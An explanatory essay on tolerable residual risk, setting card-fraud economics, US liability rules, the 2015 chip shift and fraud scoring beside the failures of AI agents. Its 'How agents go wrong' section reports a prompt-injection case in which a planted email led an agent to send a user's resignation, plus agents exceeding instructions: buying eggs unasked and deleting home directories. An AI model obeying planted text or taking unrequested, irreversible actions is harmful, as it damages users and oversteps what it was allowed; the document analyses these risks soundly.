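# Tolerable residual risk for AI agents: what payment fraud can and cannot teach

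## Residual risk, card payments and AI agents

Residual risk is the risk that remains with all safeguards in place. It is called tolerable when people accept it in return for some benefit, provided that someone monitors it and keeps it low. Card fraud is a familiar example. Banks, card networks and shops have never eliminated it, but they hold it at a rate they can afford and continue to take cards. AI agents are AI systems that use tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment card, to carry out tasks. They also still fail some of the time, and both a leading developer and a British government security expert now say that one of their main weaknesses may never go away. Judging whether the card industry's approach to fraud could work for agents first requires understanding that approach.

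### One purchase, from approval to chargeback

Suppose a thief uses a stolen credit card number to order an $80 pair of sneakers online without the cardholder's knowledge. The shop is the merchant, and the bank or processor that takes card payments on its behalf is the acquirer. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the acquirer and the issuer and writes the rules they follow.

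The OCC's *Merchant Processing* (2014), a US regulator's handbook for bank examiners, describes the steps. The shop sends the card number and the amount to its acquirer, which forwards them through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks whether the account is in good order and within its limit, and whether anyone has reported the card stolen. It sends its approval or refusal back by the same route. Money moves later, during clearing and settlement. The acquirer sends the final details to the issuer, which posts the $80 to the cardholder's account and pays the acquirer through the network. The acquirer pays the shop, and the shop ships the sneakers.

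Some weeks later the cardholder finds the charge on a statement and disputes it. The issuer posts a temporary credit and asks the shop for evidence that the purchase was genuine. If the shop has none, the issuer takes the $80 back from the merchant's side. This forced return of a disputed card payment to the cardholder is called a chargeback. The acquirer can contest it on the shop's behalf, and the network arbitrates if the two sides still disagree. If the shop has gone bankrupt, the acquirer must pay, and it remains exposed for up to 180 days. The OCC warns that chargebacks from a single bad merchant can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, enough in some cases to make a bank fail.

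Patrick McKenzie's *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2022), an essay often quoted in the payments industry, describes the allocation of fraud losses as a waterfall. The loss falls first on the cardholder, whose share is capped by American rules, then passes to the issuer, the processor and finally the merchant, who usually bears it. These losses rarely lead to lawsuits. McKenzie's later commentary, *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, explains that suing over an $80 order might take 18 months and cost $100,000.

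The industry expresses the outcome as a rate, the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments in the same period. The usual unit is the basis point, one hundredth of one percent. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, a report from December 2025, put fraud on debit cards from large US banks at 17.6 basis points in 2023, or $17.63 per $10,000 spent. A little over one purchase in a thousand was fraudulent, and the average fraudulent purchase lost $78. Across all purchases, fraud losses averaged between 8 and 9 cents per purchase, and the average purchase was about $49.

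The rate was 7.8 basis points in 2011, so the level the American card business tolerates has more than doubled. The rate also varies by place and by the denominator used. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed divides card-not-present fraud (mostly online) by card-not-present payments alone. On that measure, American debit cards had a higher fraud rate in 2023 than cards in Australia (19.2 basis points) or the European Economic Area (10.3).

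### Why the cheapest level of fraud is above zero

McKenzie imagines a newly hired director of fraud who has to propose a target for fraud to the chief executive. A target of zero would be as silly as a marketing budget of zero, because checks that stop thieves also turn away some customers. Each extra box on a checkout form loses a few buyers. Requiring every new customer to come in and shake hands would stop most foreign fraud gangs, but it would also limit the shop to people who live nearby.

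Cooper and Zywicki (2017), in *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction*, a working paper from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, express the same idea in a small model. As a payment system takes more care, c, fraud losses L(c) fall and friction costs f(c) rise. The system should minimize the total, TC(c) = L(c) + f(c). For smooth curves, the minimum is at the level of care c* where −L′(c*) = f′(c*), which means the last dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of fraud.

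Friction includes slower payments as well as equipment and staff. The paper cites a 2016 newspaper test in which paying with one of America's new chip cards took 13 seconds, against 6 for a swipe. Friction also includes false declines, which are legitimate payments refused because they looked fraudulent. A false decline is a nuisance to a shopper with a second card, but it is serious for someone buying medicine with their only card. It helps to count this turned-away business separately, which gives three costs to add up. The table does this for an invented shop that receives $10 million of orders a year.

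| Level of checking | Fraud losses | Fraud rate (basis points) | Prevention costs | Profit lost on good orders turned away | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | 100 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Basic | $40,000 | 40 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| Moderate | $20,000 | 20 | $18,000 | $10,000 | $48,000 |
| Strict | $12,000 | 12 | $30,000 | $22,000 | $64,000 |
| Extreme | $1,000 | 1 | $90,000 | $150,000 | $241,000 |

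Moving from basic to moderate checks costs the shop another $13,000, including lost orders, and prevents $20,000 of fraud. Moving from moderate to strict checks costs another $24,000 and prevents only $8,000. Of these five settings, the shop should therefore choose the moderate one and accept $20,000 of fraud a year. If it could adjust its checks continuously, it would tighten them until the next dollar of cost prevented just a dollar of fraud.

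The fraud risk a shop can accept depends on its profit margin. Suppose an item sells for p and costs the shop k to supply, and an order has probability q of being fraudulent. Accepting the order earns p − k if the buyer is honest and loses k if not, so the expected gain is (p − k) − qp. That is positive when q is below (p − k)/p, which is the shop's profit margin. A software company with a 90 percent margin gains on average from accepting an order that is 80 percent likely to be fraudulent. A seller of game consoles with a 10 percent margin should refuse, or at least check further, any order with a fraud risk above 10 percent. Chargeback fees and network penalties lower both thresholds, but the gap between them matches what McKenzie reports. Sellers of digital goods accept orders readily, while sellers of expensive hardware hold first orders until someone has spoken to the buyer.

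The argument depends on the shape of the curves. If a cheap fix removed all fraud, zero would be the right target. The argument is also hard to check against data. In the Federal Reserve's survey, issuers spent 2.8 cents per debit transaction on fraud prevention and lost 2.4 cents to fraud. These figures are consistent with firms weighing one cost against the other, but they are averages, and the theory concerns how much fraud loss the next dollar spent on prevention would avoid.

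The more serious difficulty is deciding whose costs to count. Cooper and Zywicki assume, as a first approximation, that a card network makes the choices a planner for the whole of society would make. Home Depot and Kroger presumably disagreed, since they had filed antitrust suits against Visa the year before. A merchant adding up its own costs also leaves out the time a cardholder spends on the phone to the bank. McKenzie allows for this too, and sees a role for regulation where firms can "spend other people's risk budgets," with identity theft as the example.

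McKenzie took the idea from the writer Dan Davies, who calls fraud "an equilibrium quantity", meaning that the amount of fraud in an economy follows from a decision about how much to check. In a managed equilibrium, losses persist at a rate that those who bear them have priced and can adjust.

### How agents go wrong

In the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the model views web pages and clicks and types in them as the user would. If the user is logged in to an email account or a shop, the agent can act there too. The product is designed to do this, but the access also gives attackers a new target.

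Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case that the company's automated attacker found in testing. The attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, treated the planted text as a genuine instruction, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained a new version of the model against such attacks.

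Training lowers the odds of such a failure without ruling it out. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing the problem with an older attack. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into an ordinary web form, and programmers can prevent it by writing the query so that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. They have no equivalent for a language model, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Fortune (2025) quoted George Chalhoub of University College London making a similar point, that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions." David C concludes that organizations should treat prompt injection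 as a residual risk, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker, by exceeding their instructions. In a February 2025 Washington Post column, Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen without asking him. OpenAI admitted that this was a mistake and that Operator's safeguards should have made it ask first.

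The same kind of error can cause greater losses than the price of eggs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.6, a 2026 OpenAI model, had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases. The users had given the model full access to their computers, and it wiped the entire home directory while trying to redirect a temporary folder. In its system card, a pre-release risk report, OpenAI had already noted that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, though the absolute rate was still low.

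### The comparison with scams

In a December 2025 post on Atlas, OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'," and aims to keep making attacks harder and more expensive. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends assuming that some manipulation of agents will succeed and limiting what it can achieve. It compares this to how a company lets support staff issue refunds. The company expects some customers to lie to staff, so it uses software to cap the refund any one customer can get.

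The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and misplaced trust, and people can learn to resist them, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that the developer is responsible for fixing. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least makes it seem acceptable that agents fall for tricks because people do. OpenAI's post gives this criticism some support, since it ends by advising users to stay logged out where they can, read confirmation requests carefully and keep their instructions narrow.

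The Decoder is right about where the flaw lies, but tolerating a flaw doesn't necessarily relieve the developer of responsibility for it. Card payments also have a technical weakness: someone who has copied a card's details can often pass for its owner. McKenzie says outright that the fraud is possible by design. The rules accept that weakness and still assign most of the losses to firms. According to the Federal Reserve's 2023 figures, merchants bore about 65 percent of the losses from card-not-present debit fraud, issuers about 22 percent and cardholders about 13 percent.

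Such a split may not last. Cardholders' share of losses from all debit card fraud rose from under 2 percent in 2011 to almost 22 percent in 2023, and prepaid cards were among the worst cases. Accepting that some losses will happen doesn't settle who pays for them. OpenAI's post accepts that some will happen and offers users precautions, but it doesn't mention compensation.

### Five questions

Card fraud is tolerable because of particular features of the losses and the rules that govern them. Five questions test whether another kind of loss shares these features.

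1. Is the loss bounded? A stolen card is worth at most its credit limit or the balance behind it, and the average fraudulent debit purchase costs $78. An agent with access to someone's email or files has no natural ceiling of that kind, though a developer can sometimes build one, as with the cap on refunds.

2. Can it be reversed? A chargeback returns the cardholder's money, even if the sneakers are gone for good. Nobody can recall tax documents that an agent has already forwarded to a stranger.

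3. Are losses independent of each other? Millions of small, unrelated frauds add up to a fairly steady total that a firm can budget for. Cards don't fully meet this condition: the thieves who broke into the retailer Target took about 40 million card numbers at once. With agents the worry is correlated failure, many failures at once from one shared cause, because an attack that works on one copy of a model may well work on every other copy.

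4. Is the rate measured? The Federal Reserve collects fraud losses from every large debit card issuer and publishes them every two years. Developers of agents publish attack success rates from tests, which give the share of attacks that work but leave out how many attacks people face and what they lose.

5. Does it fall on someone able both to pay and to prevent it? A large merchant can absorb a chargeback and can also change its checks the next day. A cardholder can do little about a breach at a shop, and a small merchant may be unable to pay, which is why the acquirer stands behind it. For an agent the candidates include the user who approves an action, the business that deploys the agent and the developer that trained the model.

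## American card rules: the $50 limit and the 2015 chip-card shift

In the United States, federal law limits what a cardholder can lose to card fraud, and the card networks' contracts divide most of the rest between issuers and merchants. Both are written on the assumption that nobody will get the money back from the thief, so one of the innocent parties has to pay. Which party pays affects how much fraud there is, because whoever expects to pay has a reason to prevent it.

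### What a cardholder can lose

The payments lawyer Duncan Douglass explains in *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems* (2009) that the Truth in Lending Act and the Federal Reserve's Regulation Z cap a credit cardholder's loss at $50. The cap covers all the unauthorized purchases together, however many there are and however late the cardholder notices them. Once cardholders tell the issuer, they owe nothing for any further fraud. If a thief spends $30 before the report and $3,000 after it, the cardholder owes at most $30. The same limit applies when the thief has only the card number, as in the sneakers order.

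A purchase counts as unauthorized if the person making it had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card and the cardholder got no benefit from it. That test is harder to apply to an AI agent that the cardholder has asked to shop than to a pickpocket.

Debit cards fall under different rules, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the Federal Reserve's Regulation E. Under them, the liability limit depends on how quickly the cardholder reports the problem.

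| When the cardholder reports | Most the cardholder can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card is missing | $50 |
| Later than that | $500, of which at most $50 can come from the first two days |
| More than 60 days after the issuer sends a statement showing the fraud | The amounts above, plus everything taken after the 60th day |

Suppose someone notices on Monday that their debit card is gone. The thief spends $200 by Wednesday and another $900 over the following week. If the cardholder reports the loss on Wednesday, they owe at most $50. If they wait until the end of the following week, they owe up to $500, which is $50 from the first two days and $450 of the later $900. If they also ignore their bank statements and the thief is still draining the account months later, the law sets no limit on what they can owe for those later thefts.

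The networks promise more than the law requires. Under their "zero liability" policies, which they advertise heavily, the cardholder normally pays nothing at all.

The usual economic argument for such rules is that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. An issuer sees millions of payments and can block a card within seconds, while a cardholder can do little more than guard the card and read the statements. The debit steps fit this reasoning fairly well, since the cardholder is often the only person who knows that a card is missing, and reporting it promptly takes only a phone call.

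Congress wanted to protect consumers, though, and Douglass points out that reducing total fraud was often not the main aim of these rules. The protection covers even careless consumers, since an issuer can't charge a debit cardholder more for failing to look after the card. Douglass cites a survey for Interac, the Canadian debit network, in which 60 percent of Canadians did not shield their PIN when they thought nobody was watching, and 37 percent did not shield it even when they knew somebody could see. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else pays.

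Douglass thinks making cardholders pay a larger share of fraud losses would probably reduce fraud somewhat, but he doesn't expect it to happen. Legislators have been moving toward more consumer protection, and the networks need people to feel safe using cards. A cardholder who fears losing $500 may go back to cash, and the network would lose the fees on that person's honest purchases.

### Issuers pay in stores, merchants pay online

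Federal law moves the loss from the cardholder to the issuer. Whether the issuer can then pass it on depends on the card network's rules, and above all on whether the card was physically present. Under the rules Douglass described in 2009, the issuer paid for the fraud if the shop had swiped the card and got a signature.

An online shop had a much harder case to make. It had to show that it had checked the billing address when the issuer approved the payment, that it had sent the goods to that address, and that they had arrived. Thieves normally want the goods sent somewhere else, so the shop usually lost the dispute and the money went back through a chargeback.

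This arrangement weakened incentives to prevent fraud both in stores and online. A store clerk had little reason to compare signatures, since the store would not pay if they differed. Issuers had little reason to promote the password checks that Visa and Mastercard had developed for online purchases, because the checks annoyed customers and mostly saved merchants money. When a shop used them, the networks made the issuer liable for fraud on that purchase.

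### Where the losses fell in 2023

The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025) has the latest figures for debit cards. They cover banks and other issuers with at least $10 billion in assets and exclude cash machine withdrawals. Fraud losses in 2023 were 17.6 basis points of the amount spent. Merchants bore 49.9 percent of these losses, issuers 28.3 percent and cardholders 21.8 percent.

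| Fraud losses in basis points of debit spending | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Issuers | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Cardholders | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Total | 7.8 | 17.6 |

The total rose by almost 10 basis points, but the issuers' part rose by only 0.3. Nearly all of the increase fell on merchants and cardholders, even though the issuer approves or refuses each payment.

Merchants' losses rose largely because people now buy more online, where merchants bear most of the fraud. Card-not-present purchases made up almost half of debit spending by value in 2023 and 54.3 percent of fraud losses. Lost and stolen cards accounted for 22.2 percent of the losses and counterfeit cards for 17.5 percent.

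The cardholders' share is harder to explain, given the zero-liability promises. The legal limits alone would allow it, since cardholders can be charged up to $50 and the average fraudulent purchase is $78. The promises are supposed to remove that liability, but they presumably help only people who report the fraud in time and convince the issuer it happened. The Federal Reserve found that cardholders' share had risen for every type of fraud, especially for counterfeit and prepaid cards. On prepaid cards, fraud reached 312.6 basis points in 2023, up from 222.1 two years earlier, and cardholders bore 56.3 percent of it. Most of those losses came from lost or stolen cards.

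### How fees spread the issuers' losses

Issuers recover much of their fraud losses through the interchange fee, a small charge that the merchant's side pays the issuer on every card purchase. The fee pools losses, because small payments on many honest purchases cover a small number of frauds. The fraud part of the fee is unusually easy to see on American debit cards.

In 2010 Congress passed the Durbin Amendment, which required the Federal Reserve to limit debit interchange fees. The cap applies to the same large issuers. The Federal Reserve's *Average Debit Card Interchange Fee by Payment Card Network* lists it as 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase, plus one cent for issuers that qualify for a fraud-prevention adjustment. An issuer can therefore receive at most 21 + 4 + 1 = 26 cents on an $80 purchase.

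The 4 cents is the fraud allowance. The Federal Reserve's *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing* (2023), which proposed revising the cap, explains that the agency based the percentage on issuers' fraud losses. At 0.05 percent, or 5 basis points, the allowance from 2,000 purchases of $80 pays for one fraudulent $80 purchase. The proposal says that the losses behind the percentage had fallen since the original rule. On the averages in the table, however, issuers lost about 5 basis points in both 2011 and 2023, so the allowance roughly matched their losses in those years.

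Because the allowance is a flat percentage, issuers have a reason to fight fraud. A bank that loses 3 basis points to fraud keeps the other 2, while a bank that loses 8 has to cover the extra 3 from other funds. That incentive would disappear if merchants instead repaid each bank's actual losses. Online shops can still reasonably feel that they pay twice, because they contribute to issuers' losses on every order and also bear most of the fraud on their own sales.

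The allowance may not last. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop, sued the Federal Reserve over the cap, and a federal judge ruled in its favor in August 2025. Consumer Finance Monitor's *ND district court invalidates longstanding debit card interchange rule* (2025) reports that the judge barred the Federal Reserve from counting costs beyond the incremental cost of authorizing, clearing and settling a payment. The disputed costs included issuers' fraud losses.

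On October 26, 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for North Dakota and six other states, unanimously agreed that the agency must rewrite the rule. According to KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026), the decision takes effect only after the Federal Reserve has had a chance to appeal further. The existing cap applies until then.

Other courts may disagree. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that a federal judge in Kentucky had upheld the same regulation. *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks* (Pizzolato, 2026) reported that the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, would hear a second challenge in October. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has asked the judges in that case to leave the cap in place while it corrects any errors they find.

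If banks lost the allowance, they would still have to reimburse cardholders. They would need to cover the same losses from account fees or other income, or refuse more payments. Bank customers would then pay for some of the pool that merchants now fund.

### The October 2015 liability shift

The networks made their biggest change to combat in-store fraud in October 2015. Until then, American cards had stored the account number on a magnetic stripe. The number was the same every time, so a thief who copied it could write it onto a blank card and make purchases. A chip card sends a number that works for only one transaction, which makes a copy far less useful.

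Cooper and Zywicki report that counterfeit losses on American credit cards rose from $1.65 billion in 2011 to $2.41 billion in 2013. Losses rose partly because Europe had already moved to chips, which pushed counterfeiters toward the United States. Thieves could also get card numbers in bulk. At Home Depot, they installed malicious software on self-checkout machines and took the details of about 56 million cards.

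Chips were expensive by comparison. A chip card cost about $2 to make, against pennies for a stripe card, and a new terminal cost roughly $500 to $1,000. Card issuers and merchants also depended on each other, because a chip does nothing at a terminal that can't read it. The networks left upgrading optional but introduced a liability shift, a rule that moves a fraud loss onto the party that did not use a stated safeguard.

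Suppose a thief copies a customer's card onto a blank magnetic-stripe card and uses it to buy a $600 television in a store. After October 2015, who bore the loss depended on whether the customer's real card had a chip and whether the store's terminal could read chips.

| Customer's real card | Store's terminal | Who pays for the counterfeit purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Reads chips | Issuer |
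| Chip | Reads stripes only | Merchant |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Reads stripes only | Issuer |

If the card has a chip and the store has a chip terminal, a purchase with a copied card should normally fail, because the terminal requires a chip and the copy doesn't have one. If the fraud succeeds anyway, the issuer pays, since the store has taken the required precaution.

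When a thief uses a copy of a chip card at an old terminal, the terminal reads the copied stripe and the thief leaves with the television. The merchant's side bears the $600 loss because the issuer had paid for a chip that would probably have stopped the fraud. This was the only combination in which the 2015 rule changed who paid.

If the card had only a magnetic stripe and the store had a chip terminal, the issuer paid for the fraud, because the store could have done nothing more. The issuer also kept the loss, as before, when neither side had upgraded, since neither had taken more care than the other.

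Cooper and Zywicki borrow terms from accident law to describe the arrangement as strict liability with a defense of contributory negligence. The issuer pays whether or not it was at fault, unless the merchant skipped a precaution it was supposed to take. In theory, this gives both sides the right incentive. Merchants buy a terminal if avoiding the loss is worth the price. Issuers know that most merchants will do so, so they expect to pay for the remaining fraud and try to reduce it too.

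They also argue that the shift worked better than an order to upgrade would have, because merchants face very different risks. If a terminal costs $750 and lasts five years, it costs $150 a year. An electronics store that expects $2,000 of counterfeit fraud a year should buy one at once, but a sandwich shop that expects $20 should keep its old terminal and pay for the occasional fraud. An order to upgrade would make the sandwich shop spend $150 a year to prevent $20 of fraud.

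Many small firms seem to have made this kind of calculation. In a July 2015 Wells Fargo survey cited by Cooper and Zywicki, only 29 percent of merchants planned to upgrade and 21 percent never intended to. Of those who were not going to upgrade by October, 46 percent did not want to pay for the terminal and 41 percent were not concerned about the liability shift. Those 41 percent may have judged their risk correctly or not understood it.

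The calculation also leaves out the thief's response. When the electronics store buys a terminal, the thief can try the sandwich shop instead or use the stolen number online.

### Fraud moves online

*Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports the results of the Federal Reserve Payments Study's survey of card networks about fraud in 2015 and 2016. Chip payments rose from 3.2 percent of in-person card spending in 2015 to 26.4 percent in 2016. The figures below cover credit and debit cards together.

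| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |
| Fraud as a share of all card spending | 13.55 basis points | 13.46 basis points |

In-person fraud fell by about a fifth and remote fraud rose by about a third, while the overall fraud rate barely changed. As a share of spending, in-person fraud fell from 12.17 to 9.34 basis points, and remote fraud reached 18.71.

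These numbers fit with chips pushing thieves online, but they can't show how many thieves moved. Remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion while in-person fraud fell by only $0.77 billion, so something else probably added to remote fraud too. The comparison covers just two years, and the new rule already applied for the last three months of the first. The figures count fraudulent payments that went through, including money later recovered.

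Chips worked against counterfeiting, the fraud they were designed to stop. Cooper and Zywicki report that counterfeit losses in Britain, which had its own liability shift about a decade earlier, fell from £129.7 million in 2004 to £43.4 million in 2013.

Fraud's move online hurt American merchants even if they had bought chip terminals. The issuer bore the loss when a counterfeit card was used at a chip terminal, but if the same stolen number was used on the merchant's website, the merchant usually bore it through a chargeback. A safeguard that covers only one route can therefore leave total fraud about the same but change who pays for it.

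### Do the networks choose efficient rules?

The private companies that wrote the 2015 rule had their own interests in the outcome. Cooper and Zywicki assume that a card network makes the choice that a planner acting for society would make. They defend this assumption by arguing that consumers eventually bear the costs of both fraud and fraud prevention through prices, so a network that wants its cards to be valuable has a reason to keep the total low.

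Their model has two kinds of precaution: P at the point of sale, such as a chip terminal, and N in the network, such as the issuer's computer checks. A unit of P costs φ and a unit of N costs θ. If a card payment is worth u to the consumer, its net value is u − L(P, N) − φP − θN, where L is the expected fraud loss. The best mix satisfies −∂L/∂P = φ and −∂L/∂N = θ, which applies the earlier rule for a single level of care to each precaution separately. If network checks become cheaper, the best mix includes more of them and less precaution by stores.

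America may have adopted chips so late because its card issuers could check each payment live over cheap telecommunications lines. In Britain, telecommunications were slow and expensive, so shops often held card payments and sent them to the bank in batches. Shops therefore had to catch fraud at the counter, and chips with PINs suited that job. When Britain adopted chips, its fraud rate was about 14 basis points, against 5 in the United States.

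The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that networks behave like planners. The delay also saved American issuers the cost of replacing their cards, so a network that cared only about its issuers might have waited just as long.

Creti and Verdier (2011), in *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms*, study a profit-seeking monopoly network and ask when its choice is also the best one for society. In their model, a thief intercepts a payment with probability x, and the merchant can spend money to raise the probability q of detecting it. An undetected fraud causes a loss L. The law fixes the consumer's share of that loss, and the network then divides the rest between itself and the merchant.

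A merchant with a share s of the losses expects to lose s·x·(1 − q)·L on each payment, so detection is worth more to a merchant with a larger share. Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and each fraud costs $80, for an expected loss of 8 cents per payment. A tool that costs 3 cents per payment and catches half the fraud saves 4 cents, so it's worth buying. A merchant who bears all the losses will buy it, but one who bears half won't, because the tool saves that merchant only 2 cents.

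The network can't put all fraud losses on merchants, because some would stop taking cards. It has to balance better detection, which attracts consumers, against losing those merchants. Creti and Verdier find that when consumers bear none of the loss and extra spending always improves detection, the split of losses that earns the network the most is also the best one for society. This supports the planner assumption under roughly the conditions that zero-liability policies are meant to create.

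The result does not hold when the network also spends money to prevent fraud. Merchants benefit from that spending, and the network can take back some of the benefit by making them liable for more than the socially best share of losses. The result also fails when merchants are risk averse, meaning they would pay extra to avoid an uncertain loss, because bearing a larger share of the losses may not lead them to invest more in prevention.

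Both exceptions look realistic. Issuers and networks spend heavily on fraud detection, and a small shop has good reason to fear one large chargeback more than a steady fee with the same average cost. The model doesn't estimate how far actual rules are from the best ones, but it gives merchants' complaints a theoretical basis that the planner assumption rules out.

The sharpest of those complaints concerned PINs. European chip cards generally required a PIN, but in 2015 the American networks required only a signature, and for many purchases under about $50 they required nothing. In their antitrust suits, Home Depot, Kroger and a group of smaller merchants objected that the networks would not let them send chip debit payments over PIN networks. The merchants had paid for new terminals but could not use the check they considered safer.

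Cooper and Zywicki reply that PINs would slow down payments and do little about counterfeiting, which chips already address. They cite an industry estimate that counterfeit cards caused 45 percent of credit card fraud losses and lost or stolen cards only 9 percent. They also suspect that large merchants wanted PINs mainly to make payments cheaper. Later fee data make that motive plausible. The Federal Reserve found that in 2023 the average interchange fee for debit cards exempt from the federal cap was 27 cents on networks that traditionally handled PIN payments and 62 cents on those that traditionally handled signatures.

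Merchants' interest in lower fees doesn't make them wrong about security. Gerdes and colleagues found that fraud on in-person payments in 2015 was 3.99 basis points with a PIN, counting cash withdrawals, and 12.78 without one. Cooper and Zywicki warn that signature cards look worse partly because people use them online, but that can't explain this gap, since both figures are for in-person payments. Differences in where people use PINs might explain some of it.

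The mix of fraud types has also changed since the dispute began. In 2023, lost and stolen debit cards caused more fraud than counterfeit ones, which strengthens the case for a PIN in stores. But more than half of debit fraud took place without the card present, and a PIN at the checkout counter would not have prevented it.

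## Fraud scoring and Visa's limits on merchants

Shops and card issuers rely on a fraud score to estimate how risky each online payment is. A computer model produces this number before anyone approves the payment. Each merchant can then decide how much risk to accept, up to a limit that Visa sets.

### From signals to a score

The model starts from signals available within moments of the buyer clicking "pay." Stripe's *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs*, a guide from a large payment processor, mentions velocity (how many payments someone has attempted in a short time), the size of the payment, and checks of the billing address and the card's security code. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026) describes a Canadian program in which Visa rewards merchants for sharing more data. If a merchant shares the buyer's device ID, IP address, email address and billing address, the interchange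 fee on qualifying credit card payments falls by 10 basis points, less a new charge of 5 basis points. Purchase history also helps, and McKenzie says this is a major reason so many shops want customers to open accounts.

To train the model, a company takes many past payments and marks those that later led to a dispute or a fraud report. It then fits a formula that separates the marked payments from the rest, using only what the shop or bank knew at the time of purchase.

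Suppose the $80 sneakers order comes from a new account, the delivery address is far from the billing address, and the same device has tried three other cards in the past ten minutes. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, but together they might produce a score of 0.35. If the model is well calibrated, about 35 in 100 orders with that score are fraudulent.

A shop uses thresholds to turn the score into a decision. It might approve orders that score below 0.05, decline those above 0.80 and review the rest by having an employee look at the order or texting the buyer a code. If the shop goes ahead, the issuer runs its own model when the approval request arrives, and can approve the payment, refuse it or demand an extra identity check.

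Manual review is slow, and better models can replace much of it. PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026) reports on Raise, a gift card exchange that used to review as many as 18 percent of its orders by hand. With custom models from the fraud-prevention company Sardine, it now reviews 0.25 percent, and its chargeback rate has fallen from 0.53 to 0.29 percent. This is a vendor's success story, and the review and chargeback rates don't show how many honest buyers the new models turn away.

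### When a risky order is worth accepting

The earlier rule of thumb, that a shop should accept an order if the risk of fraud is below its profit margin, left out the fee a merchant pays when a customer disputes a payment. Let A be the price of the order, m the gross margin, f the dispute fee and p the probability of fraud. An honest order earns mA. A fraudulent one costs the merchant the goods, worth (1 − m)A, plus the fee. Declining earns nothing, so the merchant should accept when

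(1 − p)mA > p((1 − m)A + f).

Multiplying out gives mA − pmA > pA − pmA + pf. The pmA terms cancel, leaving p < mA/(A + f). The table shows this limit for a dispute fee of $15.

| Gross margin | Highest fraud risk worth accepting on a $100 order | On a $10 order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4.3 percent | 2 percent |
| 30 percent | 26 percent | 12 percent |
| 90 percent | 78 percent | 36 percent |

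Even with the fee included, high-margin sellers can tolerate far more fraud than low-margin ones. A shop with a 5 percent margin needs the profit from 22 legitimate $100 orders to cover the loss from one fraudulent order, while a software company with a 90 percent margin needs only one. The fee matters most on small orders, where it can exceed the price of the goods.

A shop can also review an order before deciding whether to accept or decline it. Suppose a review costs $5 and always gives the right answer. On a $100 order with a 30 percent margin, a fraud costs the shop $85, so reviewing is better than accepting outright once the risk of fraud, p, exceeds 5/85, or about 6 percent. Reviewing is better than declining as long as the expected profit from an honest buyer, (1 − p) × $30, is more than $5, which is true up to a risk of about 83 percent. At a 5 percent margin, the review would use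 up the whole $5 profit, so the shop should never pay for it. On a $500 game console with a 10 percent margin, the shop could make $50 or lose $465, so a review is worthwhile at any risk between about 1 and 90 percent. This helps explain why sellers of expensive hardware phone new customers despite their thin margins.

These sums still leave out what fraud costs cardholders and issuers, so a high-margin merchant can profitably accept more fraud than they would like.

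### Why the models stay imperfect

The rule needs an accurate p, but the data companies use to estimate it have several defects. In a theoretical paper, *The Fundamental Limits of Fraud Detection in Card Payment Networks*, Mastercard researcher Dhama (2026) argues that these defects limit any model, however sophisticated.

Fraud labels arrive late because a cardholder may take weeks to notice a charge, and a thief can keep using a new method in the meantime. Some labels never arrive, because issuers don't always think a small fraud is worth reporting. Nobody learns whether a declined payment was fraudulent. If a shop's model rejects every order going to a certain country, no legitimate order to that country will go through and provide the data to correct the model.

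Other labels are wrong because cardholders dispute purchases that they or their families made, which is called first-party misuse or friendly fraud. Visa calls it one of the top reasons for disputes and says that many cases come from confusion, such as forgetting a purchase or not realizing that a relative used the card. A model trained on those disputes learns to treat some good customers as fraudsters.

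Dhama combines these problems in a lower bound on regret, which is the extra loss a system suffers compared with the best rule it could have chosen in hindsight from a given set. Over T payments, with three possible actions (approve, challenge or decline), regret in the worst case is at least a constant times the square root of

(3T + D) log N / [(1 − γ)(1 − δ)(1 − ε)²].

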